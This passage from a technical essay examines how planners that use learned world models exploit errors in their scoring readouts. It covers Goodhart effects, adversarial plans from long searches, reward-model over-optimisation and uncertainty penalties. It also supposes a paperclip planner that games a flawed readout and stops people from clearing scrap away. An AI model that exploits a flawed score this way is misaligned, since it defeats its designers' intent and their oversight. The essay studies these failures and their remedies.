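Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}$ is the world model's usual loss, $W$ is a linear readout, $d$ is the number of coordinates in $p_t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. The same readout has to work on both encoded and predicted latent states because the planner compares them. After training, the researchers discarded $W$, and the planner again scored plans by their latent distance from a goal image.

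The table gives the resulting changes in success rate, in percentage points, over 2,000 trials per task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Task | Success before | Hand supervised | Object supervised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.1* |
| Putting a pod in a coffee machine | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9* | −0.6 |
| Moving a cube | 68.5% | +0.3 | +3.4* | +3.3* |
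| Pushing a block | 91.5% | +2.0* | +0.2 | +3.5* |

The best version for each task gained only three to five points. Supervising the hand's position unsurprisingly made no difference on the cube-moving task, where that position did not count towards success.

On the stacking task, the averages hide two opposite effects. In about half the trials, the cubes were already in place and only the hand had to move. Supervising the hand alone raised success in those trials by 5.9 points but lowered it by 8.2 points in the trials where a cube had to move. Supervising the cubes alone lowered success by 7.9 points in the hand-only trials and raised it by 6.8 points in the others. A worse readout of the hand cannot explain the loss in the hand-only trials, because supervising the cubes had made the hand's position easier to read.

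A readable quantity may have little effect on latent distance, because a readout can amplify a small signal and the distance calculation does not. Suppose one entry of the latent state changes by 0.01 for each centimetre the hand moves, and another changes by 0.1 when a shadow shifts. A linear readout recovers the hand's position exactly by multiplying the first entry by 100. But a hand 2 cm out of place adds only 0.0004 to the squared distance, while the shadow's shift adds 0.01. A planner that minimizes this distance would therefore choose a state with the hand 9 cm from its target over one with the hand on target and the shadow shifted.

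That explanation is also incomplete. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, supervision cut the error in reading the hand's position from predicted states from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, yet the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Hara and Suzuki then tried putting all the latent dimensions on the same scale and measuring distance along the directions that encode the hand's position, but neither change restored the original success rate.

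Another test measured how well the latent distance ranked plans by mixing a demonstrated plan with 63 noisy copies of it. The demonstration ranked in the top five 50% of the time before supervision and 85% after supervision of the hand, but the supervised model was no better at stacking. A planner's search can reach plans very different from these noisy copies. On the coffee task, the supervised model predicted that the chosen plans would leave the hand about 2 cm from its target, but the hand ended nearly 5 cm away. The auxiliary loss had made the predicted position easier to read, but the prediction was still inaccurate.

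### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

A paperclip planner would more naturally use the readout as its score, so any error would directly affect how it ranks plans. To see how that error affects which plans are selected, we can suppose that each plan's utility $U$, measured relative to the average plan, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The readout returns a score $S = U + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $U$ and follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.

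The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.16. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking plan therefore scores about 10.2. Its expected utility is only a tenth of that:

$$E[U \mid S] = \frac{1}{1+9}\,S$$

The plan that search picks using the inaccurate readout has a true value of about 1.0, whereas search with a perfect readout would have found a plan worth 3.2. The readout's errors average zero across all 1,000 plans, but it overrates the chosen plan by about 9.2.

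| Plans compared | Score of the best-looking plan | Its utility | Utility with a perfect readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

More search still helps in this example, but very slowly. Comparing a million plans with the poor readout gives the same result as comparing ten with a perfect one. Halving the readout's error would help more, raising the utility of the best-looking plan out of 1,000 from 1.0 to 1.8.

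The calculation assumes that errors have nothing to do with utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For bell curves, they show that the expected utility of plans scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$E[U \mid S > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of utility, $b$ the variance of the error, and $c$ their covariance. With $a=1$, $b=9$ and $c=0$, the fraction is the same one tenth as before.

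Suppose instead that the readout counts scrap wire as paperclips. Wire that becomes scrap cannot become clips, so the readout overrates the worst plans most, and $c$ is negative. With $c=-2$ the fraction becomes $-1/6$, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about $-1.3$. The planner would do better by choosing at random, and searching longer would make the result worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi guarantee that selection keeps raising utility only if utility varies more than the error does, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

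### When more search stops being useful

Whether more search helps also depends on how often very large errors occur. Errors that follow a bell curve have a light tail, meaning that values far from the average are extremely rare. A heavy tail falls off more slowly. For example, if the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, one plan in a million has an error above 100. When utility follows a bell curve, only one plan in a billion is six standard deviations better than average, so almost every plan that scores 100 is an ordinary plan with a huge error.

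Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that utility and error are independent and that the planner accepts only plans that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and utility's tail is sufficiently lighter, expected utility approaches that of an average plan as the threshold rises, so the benefit of searching disappears in the limit.

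A real factory can make only so many clips, so its utility has an upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this case by assuming that utility is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises expected utility up to a point, then has no further effect. When the errors follow a power law, such as the $1/x^3$ tail above, expected utility rises at first, then falls back to the average.

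The fall happens because the worst plans need the largest errors to reach a high score. With the $1/x^3$ tail, errors above a given size exceed it by half that size on average. To score above 10, a plan with a utility of 1 needs an error above 9, and the plans that reach this score average 14.5. A plan with a utility of 0 needs an error above 10, and the plans that reach this score average 15. So among high-scoring plans, a higher score is a sign of lower utility.

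These results make precise Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the effect benign while the goal keeps improving, weak when further optimisation becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful. Harm may appear only after a lot of search. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where utility and error both follow power laws, it began only when selection kept about one plan in four million.

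When errors depend on utility, there may be no limit to the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tails are heaviest for the worst outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, expected utility falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example in which utility falls towards its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Measuring the tail therefore isn't enough to tell whether a readout is safe to optimise.

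El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. They compared 100,000 settings of the system using a measure that underestimated the drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, where the best available setting would have scored 56,539.

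In practice, designers usually know only a readout's average error on typical cases. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what this guarantees when a language model draws $N$ answers to a question and a reward model, trained to score answers, picks one. If the reward model's average squared error on typical answers is $\varepsilon^2$, then for large enough $N$ the loss compared with a good policy is at most about

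$$R\,C\,\frac{\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is larger when the language model rarely produces good answers. The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer becomes more likely, while the second grows because more draws also turn up more of the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

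A readout can have a small average error and still make the kind of mistake that causes this. Suppose a clip counter is right except on one plan in 1,000, where a reflection makes it count 50 clips too many. Its root-mean-square error is only 1.6 clips. Yet a random draw of 300 plans includes at least one such plan 26% of the time, and a draw of 9,000 almost always does. The cross-entropy method would then concentrate its next draws around that plan.

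### Experiments with longer searches

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether real planners search too long. They took published world models, ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds, and carried out the current plan from the same starting point after each round. In the Wall task, the agent had to go through a door into another room. The plans succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

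They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. To measure how often a search replaced a good plan with an adversarial one, they counted the problems where some round of the search found a working plan but the final plan failed. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that some round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

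Much of the trouble on Wall came from bad data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The risk for a model with clean data is therefore smaller than the results on Wall suggest, but planners also lost good plans in tasks that involved moving a cube and steering a jointed arm.

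Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference in distance between two plans remained when they ran both. On Wall, an average of 85% remained after ten rounds but only 44% after 20. By then, most of the predicted difference was error. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a reason ordinary tests can miss this. The cross-entropy method uses only its best-scoring plans, so a model can rank the whole set of candidates well and still be wrong about the few the method uses.

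Frequent replanning limits the harm from an inaccurate readout. On Wall, success reached 88% when the search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could make a second plan from where it ended up. Replanning works when a failed plan leaves the agent able to try again, but it would not recover paperclips that the arm had already dropped into a furnace.

The errors in these experiments came mainly from the predicted states, since the planner used latent distance with no separate readout. Reward models for language provide evidence about errors in the score itself. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model choose one. On school-level mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The answers did not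 get worse as their number grew, so the whole decline came from the reward model's choices.

### Incoherent action or an unintended goal

A planner that exploits errors in its score will not make as many paperclips as it could, but people disagree about what it will do instead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) that a planner acts as an adversary to a learned utility function, because it is often easier to find a strange situation that the function overrates than to do the task well. Even if the utility function is perfect, the planner can exploit the world model the same way.

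Millidge expects a planner that searches hard against an inaccurate learned utility function to act incoherently, fitting its actions to noise in that function, rather than pursue a coherent alien goal. If so, the function's accuracy limits how effectively an agent can optimise anything. A planner that searched much harder than its readout's accuracy allows would become erratic and less dangerous than a competent maximiser.

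A planner with an inaccurate readout still has a utility function, and if it always takes the highest-scoring action, it is consistent by definition, whatever the score measures. If the readout scores scrap as clips, the planner may produce scrap efficiently. It would order wire, maintain the machine and stop anyone from clearing the scrap away, all for a goal nobody intended. Baisero and Amato's corridor agent, which walked to one end and stayed there, is a small example.

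Both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends largely on where the error is. If the readout is wrong about situations that can occur, such as a bin full of scrap, the planner can bring one about. The next camera image will still score high, so the planner will tend to continue. If the transition function is wrong, the planner aims for a situation that never occurs. On Wall, the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall without trying to get there. With this kind of error, each new plan may fail in a different way, so an observer would see no consistent goal.

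Engineers could tell these cases apart by carrying out a plan, encoding the actual result and applying the readout again. If the score stays high but the clip count is low, that indicates an unintended goal that the planner can achieve, whereas a sharp drop in the score indicates that the prediction was false.

Repeating the task gives further evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a system's average squared error into two parts:

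$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. Suppose the correct result is 60 clips. A planner that makes 40 every time has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is zero. A planner that makes 40 half the time and 80 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is one.

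Hägele and colleagues applied this to language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones. Averaging over several attempts reduced the incoherence. The results lend some support to Millidge's view, but these models don't choose actions by maximising an explicit score. A planner with a fixed score and a thorough search could fail in the same way every time.

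An engineer can test whether a planner has a goal by guessing the goal and using the guess to predict the planner's choices in new situations. This is a stronger test than consistency alone, which even a machine that always jams would pass. If the planner seems to be maximising scrap, the engineer could move the scrap heap, block the usual route to it or offer a choice between scrap and clips. A planner that keeps finding new ways to get more scrap is pursuing it competently.

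Training a second readout on different examples would help show where the goal came from. If both planners end up making scrap, the cause is probably the latent state or something the two sets of examples share. If the second planner exploits a different flaw, the first planner's goal probably came from an accident in how its readout was trained. The first planner might still have pursued that goal consistently, because a fixed readout makes the same mistake every time it is given the same latent state.

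### Penalising uncertain plans

The most direct remedy is to lower the scores that the readout is least sure about:

$$g_{\text{cautious}}(z) = g(z) - \lambda\,\alpha(z)$$

Here $\alpha(z)$ estimates how uncertain the readout $g$ is about the latent state $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that 500 of the planner's 1,000 plans resemble the training recordings, and the readout's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 500 plans are unfamiliar, and the standard deviation on them is 3. Without a penalty, the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, and the plan it picks is worth about 1.0. With a penalty large enough to exclude every unfamiliar plan, it picks one worth 2.7, even though it has half as many plans to choose from.

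Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a second network. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, so it makes larger errors on unusual ones, and they use those errors as the penalty. With 512 answers per mathematics problem, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the difficult reasoning problems, where the reward model was very unreliable, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty reached 22.1%.

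Huang and colleagues draw an answer at random instead of always picking the one with the highest score. An answer's chance of selection grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so one huge error can't make a single answer dominate. They prove that this method's guaranteed performance does not get worse as the number of answers grows.

A common alternative in training language models is to penalise how far the new behaviour departs from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores have a heavy tail. A policy that picks an outcome with a score of one million once in every 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves normally, adds 100 to its average score. With a heavy enough tail, the average score can rise without limit while the measured departure approaches zero and true utility does not change. Scores with an upper limit prevent this. The two open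 reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed scores, though they note that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility.

Uncertainty penalties work less well when the planner can find bad plans whose predicted outcomes resemble the training data. Tian and colleagues measured how far each plan's predicted final state was from the nearest state in the training data. This distance was no better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. For 95% of the failed plans on the cube-moving task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

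Comparing several models makes this harder for the planner, since a plan has to exploit errors in all of them at once. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five transition functions raised success from 39% to 61%. Tian and colleagues did better with what they call a round-trip check. A small network estimates, from two successive predicted states, the sum of the actions that would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalises any plan whose actual actions add up to something else. This raised success to 76% without correcting the faulty position data. Stopping the search at its best round gave only 56%.

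The check brought no significant gain on tasks where the search had rarely gone wrong, and in one maze it lowered success from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a planner loses good plans before adding the check. The check also detects only false predictions. If the model correctly predicts that the machine will fill the bin with scrap, the actions and the predicted states agree, and the plan passes.

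*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead changes the world model's training, adding comparisons between what an action led to and what other actions would have led to. This improved planning with LeWorldModel and brought the planner's scores closer to the real results of its actions.

Penalising unfamiliar plans causes a particular problem when the goal is to maximise something. If no recording shows more than 60 clips, every plan that would make 80 is unfamiliar. A strong penalty will keep the planner from trying any of them, while a weak one may let it choose a plan that only appears to make 80. People can extend the readout's range by carrying out a few of the most promising plans, counting the clips by hand and adding the results to the training examples. They would have to repeat this as production grows, because each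 improved readout leads the search to plans that nobody has yet checked.

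## Adding a missing goal concept to a trained model

Penalties and extra checks can help a planner whose readout is usually right, but not one whose latent state contains no information about the clips. In that case, someone has to add the concept. Further training can do this if the camera image showed the clips and the encoder dropped them. If no sensor registered them, training cannot help, and the factory needs another sensor or a person who opens the box.

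### A new readout on a frozen model

The smallest change leaves the world model as it is and fits a new readout to its latent states. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, gave an early demonstration of goals supplied after training. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any rewards. Alongside the world model, it trains $K = 5$ small networks, each of which predicts the image features $\mu_k$ that will follow an action. The agent then seeks out situations where the five predictions disagree:

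$$D(z,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k(z,a) - \bar\mu(z,a) \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. Disagreement is a better guide than prediction error. A lamp that flickers at random always causes errors, but after enough examples all five networks predict the same average brightness, so $D$ falls to zero and the agent explores elsewhere.

Sekar and colleagues supplied a reward function only after the agent had explored. They used it to label every stored moment, trained a reward head on those labels, and trained a policy on rollouts imagined by the world model, with no further contact with the environment. They tested this on 20 simulated control tasks that the agent saw only through camera images. The agent came close to the performance of Dreamer, which had received the rewards from the start, and beat it on a hopping task.

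"Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models" also tested whether a model trained for one goal could be reused for others. A Dreamer agent learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, and then received rewards for running backward or for flipping in either direction. It did about as well on the new tasks as a model trained on random movements, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The Dreamer agent had probably recorded very little backward motion, so missing experience may explain its failure just as well as missing features.

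These goals were easier to add than a paperclip goal would be. The reward for running backward is the cheetah's backward speed, which the simulator knows exactly, so no one had to label the data by hand. A running cheetah also changes much of the image, so a model trained to reconstruct images is likely to keep information about its movements. In the factory, people would have to count the clips in the stored recordings, and the clips cover only a few pixels.

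Later work shows how much the result depends on the environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration drives, which are rules that reward an agent for things like prediction errors or visits to rare states. In the first test, the new reward head could not alter the world model. On body-control tasks where the agent received joint readings, many drives matched an agent trained on the task's own reward. In Craftax, a survival game seen through images, the agent has to gather resources and combine them into tools. The best drive there reached 51% of the supervised score, and many drives were no better than random exploration. We can't tell from the score alone whether the encoder lost small items on the screen, the agent never made a stone pickaxe, or the policy was at fault. A new readout would be hopeless only in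 the first case, because no number of labels can recover what a frozen encoder has discarded.

### Letting the new reward change the encoder

If designers can keep training the model, errors in the readout can also correct the encoder. Let $\theta$ be the encoder's parameters, $g$ the readout and $U$ the true count. The squared error changes with $\theta$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big(g(z)-U\big)^2 = 2\,\big(g(z)-U\big)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

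Freezing the encoder removes the last factor, so only the readout learns. If the encoder is not frozen, each miscounted image shifts it slightly in the direction that would have improved the count. Training the encoder can work even when the latent state has lost all information about the clips, because the encoder still receives an image that shows them. The designers need labelled recordings, as before, but they must also have kept the original images, not just the latent states.

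In *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) hid 75% of the features computed by the encoder's first layers and trained the system to reconstruct the whole image and predict the reward. When they removed reward prediction, performance on three robot tasks dropped sharply. They list this dependence on rewards as a limitation, because rewards may not be available in practice.

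Training a model on reward doesn't guarantee that it will represent a small object. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a red block whose position changed every time. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, was trained partly on reward, but it failed to capture the block's position and succeeded less than 20% of the time. A newer system, which learned to encode images separately from predicting what happens next, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The separation let its encoder specialize in visual detail.

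The scene also contained blue and orange blocks that had no effect on the reward. The encoder kept them, but the prediction model, which was trained afterwards on the encoder's output, left them out. Training for one goal can therefore leave out a concept that a later goal needs. To have the arm touch the blue block, someone would have to retrain the prediction model, though perhaps not the encoder.

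Adding a new goal can still require little extra training. In another experiment, Sekar and colleagues let Plan2Explore explore for 1,000 episodes, then gave it 100 to 150 episodes with rewards while the model went on learning. By the end it was competitive with Dreamer on every task. A new goal may also need little extra capacity, as in the earlier example that counted bits. Hara and Suzuki needed only one extra training term to make a robot hand's position readable. But every further goal needs its own labels and takes up some capacity, so the argument about how much an all-purpose model requires applies here.

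The order of training also matters. Keller and colleagues gave their agents new reward heads and policies, trained these briefly on the frozen model, and then let the new reward's gradients update the model while the agent collected new experience. In Craftax, training the policy for longer on the frozen model improved its initial results but made it adapt less well afterwards.

### A symbolic part of the state

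Designers who expect many related goals can build a more flexible interface. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, add a small network to DreamerV3 that estimates a few named properties from the latent state, such as an agent's coordinates. The predicted reward depends on the latent state only through these properties. For a factory model with one property, the number of clips $n$, the score would be

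$$E[U \mid z] = \sum_n p(n \mid z)\,U(n)$$

Anyone can now replace $U$ by writing a different formula, as a programmer could with a chess simulator. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 59, 60 and 61 clips. If the goal is to make as many clips as possible, this future scores 60, the expected number of clips. If the goal is at least 60 clips, it scores 0.7, and if the goal is exactly 60, it scores 0.4. $U$ can be any function of the count, and changing it requires no new labels or training.

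Together, the properties must still carry enough information to evaluate the goal. Suppose the bin and the box have separate counts, and the model assigns probability 1 to there being 53 clips in total but equal probabilities to the last clip being in the bin or the box. If it predicts the two counts independently, it will assign a probability of only one half to a total of 53, and a quarter each to 52 and 54. A planner with the goal of making exactly 53 clips would then undervalue a future that is certain to succeed.

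Tamassia and colleagues tested three levels of labelling. With full labels, the model receives the true properties of every state it visits in training. With partial labels, it receives them only in certain places, such as the centre of each room in a maze. With no labels, it must infer the properties from the reward, and it can easily get them wrong. If the only reward in training is for reaching the top-right room, the network could label every other position "bottom left" and still predict the reward perfectly. A later goal of reaching the bottom-left room would then seem to be met almost everywhere.

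The tests used four mazes and a box-pushing puzzle. After training on one goal, the agents received a new one on the opposite side of the map. Tree search solved 75.6% of the problems with the fully labelled model and 69.6% with the partly labelled one. The same search solved only 79.3% with a perfect simulator, so limited search accounts for most of the failures.

In another test, agents trained a new policy in imagination. The fully labelled models learned all five new tasks almost at once. DreamerV3 got a new reward head trained on relabelled recordings, much as in Plan2Explore. It learned the new task only in the smallest maze, and only when the whole world model could change. The difference partly reflects the labels, since DreamerV3 never had position labels. But the symbolic model without labels also adapted in four of the five environments after the same relabelling, which suggests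 that the symbolic structure itself helps.

The method fails when a goal refers to something outside the chosen vocabulary. If the designers included the arm's position and the state of the lid but not the number of clips, no formula over those properties will count clips. To add that property, they would have to label recordings and train on them, which brings back the drawbacks of the other methods.

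Even with a complete vocabulary, someone still has to write the formula. Language models can do this, but *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that for unfamiliar robot tasks they often add terms that sound plausible but have no causal effect on success. On some hard tasks, the resulting success rates were near zero. In the factory, such a formula might reward the arm for staying close to the machine. The paper's method learns from earlier tasks which variables affect the outcome, then removes the other terms before training a policy.

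### A written state compared with a written goal

A world model that describes states in ordinary words needs no special vocabulary. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) describes a model that takes a video as input and predicts, in words, a series of actions and the changes they would cause. A second network, the critic, estimates how far each predicted state is from the goal. Choosing plans by that estimate raised the system's rating by 27% in comparisons judged by people.

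Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, propose a method that needs no trained critic. Their system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn text observations into a list of objects with attributes. After the arm seals the box, the list might include "box: contents, twelve clips; lid, sealed". The language model rewrites the goal in the same form. For each object $k$ in the goal, StateFactory finds the best match $i$ in the current state and averages the results:

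$$\hat r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_i\; \mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)\;\psi(k,i)$$

Here $K$ is the number of objects in the goal, $\mathrm{sim}(d_k,d_i)$ measures how similar the two objects' names are, and $\psi$ is the average similarity of their attribute values. The similarities come from an ordinary text-embedding model, which turns phrases into vectors.

The benchmark contains 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text environments. For each step, a method has to estimate how far the agent has progressed towards a written goal. Shen and colleagues measure the error by

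$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. A perfect method scores 0, and one whose estimates have no correlation with progress scores 0.71. The comparison includes models trained on labelled examples, the critic described above, and a language model with about 20 billion parameters that simply reads the history and gives a score.

| Method | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shopping | Stacking blocks | Text adventures | Average |
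|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume steady progress | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Trained on chores only | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Critic from video model | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| Language model as judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
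| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

Shen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of five environments. When they tested each model on the other four, the error rose by 138% on average. The average error there was about 0.60, worse than that of a rule that assumes steady progress and ignores the observations. A reward head trained on one kind of factory could fail in the same way in another.

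Training on all five environments solved the problem for those five and slightly beat StateFactory, but the full training set had about 350,000 sequences, and StateFactory used none of them. StateFactory's lead over the language-model judge is small, with a correlation of roughly 0.82 against 0.79, and the judge did better at stacking blocks and at text adventures. The language models in these tests are small by current standards. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally did better, so stronger models would probably be more accurate.

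The better estimates also helped an agent choose its actions. When it used StateFactory to rank its possible next steps, its success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household chores and from 23% to 35% on science experiments.

StateFactory partly avoids the problem of discarded information because the language model sees the goal when it writes the description, so it can look for clips if the goal is to count them. But if the goal changes halfway through from one about stamps to one about clips, the existing description might leave out the twelve clips that fell into the box, and the system would have to go back to the original observations to find them. If the observations never mentioned the clips, the language model could only guess.

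The benchmark also provides little evidence about maximising. Its correct answers rise evenly from 0 to 1 as an expert completes a task, but "as many paperclips as possible" has no point of completion. An engineer could set a target of 80 clips, but nothing ensures that the embedding of "60 clips" is closer to that of "80 clips" than the embedding of "40 clips" is. If a system recorded the number of clips correctly, it would be better to compare that number with the target directly.

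### Judging imagined pictures against a sentence

A planner that works from camera images needs a way to compare an imagined image with a written goal. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, start from a model trained on videos and their descriptions. Its encoder turns a video into a grid of vectors, and its readout reduces either a video or a sentence to one vector in a shared space. They freeze both parts and train a network to predict the encoder's output for the video that a sequence of actions would produce. The planner picks the actions whose predicted video best matches the instruction. Training this network requires videos and actions but no text or rewards.

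In the main test, a robot had to move one of four cubes to one of three printed pictures. The instructions required general knowledge, such as facts about animals, landmarks or numbers, and both the pictures and the wording were new. The planner chose among twelve known motions and completed 87% of 288 tasks. Ten systems trained to map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22%. They failed mostly by making the right kind of movement with the wrong cube or destination.

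Li and colleagues also replaced the predicted videos with what would really have happened. Success rose to 93%, so prediction errors had lowered it by only about six points. The choice of video-language model mattered far more. With true futures but a smaller model from the same family, success was 33%, and with an older type of video encoder it was zero. The ability to judge an arbitrary goal came almost entirely from the pretrained readout and the latent space it belonged to.

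In one variation, the network predicted only the single summary vector instead of the full grid of vectors. It did just as well on the training tasks, at 92%, but success on the new tasks fell to 61%, so the grid's extra detail was useful for goals absent from training.

Choosing the right picture out of three is much easier than telling 40 clips from 41. The same approach succeeded 51% of the time at pushing a named cube at least 3 cm without disturbing anything else. Counting would probably be even harder, since vision-language models became much less accurate as the number of objects grew.

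Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, make the readout an answer to a question. They train a vision-language model on images, actions and text so that it can answer questions about future frames without drawing them. On simulated robot tasks, this improved on planning with models that predict pixels. A planner could ask whether the bin will hold at least $k$ clips and convert the answers into an expected count:

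$$E[U] = \sum_{k \ge 1} P(U \ge k)$$

The formula is exact for any whole-number count, but it may take 60 questions to score one future with 60 clips. A search over 9,000 such futures would then need 540,000 answers for each decision. Asking directly for the number would take fewer questions, provided the model can count that high.

All these methods take the concept of a paperclip from text and pictures that other people produced, so the factory's owners don't have to label examples to teach it to the model. They do need some counted examples to check the model's accuracy. The methods still fail when the imagined future contains no evidence of the clips, as with the sealed box.

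### Finding the first examples

Without labels or a model pretrained on the word "paperclip", an agent would have to learn the concept for itself. This would be circular, because the agent needs examples of paperclips to learn a readout, but it needs something that responds to paperclips before it can look for examples.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, study a closely related case. Their zero-shot agent receives no labelled states in advance and finds out the reward of a state only by going there. At each step it has a current estimate $\hat w$ of the reward weights, and it selects the policy $\pi_w$ that maximises

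$$\psi(s,w)^\top \hat w \;+\; \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\psi(s,w)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,w)}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_t \phi(s_t)\phi(s_t)^\top$$

The first term is the expected reward, computed from the successor features $\psi$. The second is a bonus for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely observed, and $\beta$ sets its size. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps $V$ invertible before the agent has seen every feature. If each feature marks one area of the map, $V$ records how often the agent has visited each area, and the bonus draws the agent to areas it has rarely visited.

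In a grid of 81 cells with nine features, the agent found good policies after about 100 to 150 steps, even with noisy rewards. But the agent had no reason to visit every cell, because visiting one cell in an area counted as visiting the whole area. Every reward in the test was also a weighted sum of the nine features, and Bagot and colleagues state that the method cannot proceed if the features don't encode the reward.

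Suppose the factory agent has a feature for the arm being near the box, but none for the lid being open. It moves the arm near the box several times, receives no reward, and treats that part of the factory as explored. A person would reward it for every clip it reveals, but it has no reason to try opening the lid.

General curiosity only partly solves the problem. Plan2Explore looks for disagreement about the encoder's own features, and the drives that Keller and colleagues compared take part of the latent state as input. If the encoder has dropped the clips, these methods can't distinguish a full box from an empty one, so they give the agent no more reason to open one than the other. The agent may still record useful images by accident, but curiosity won't lead it to seek more of them.

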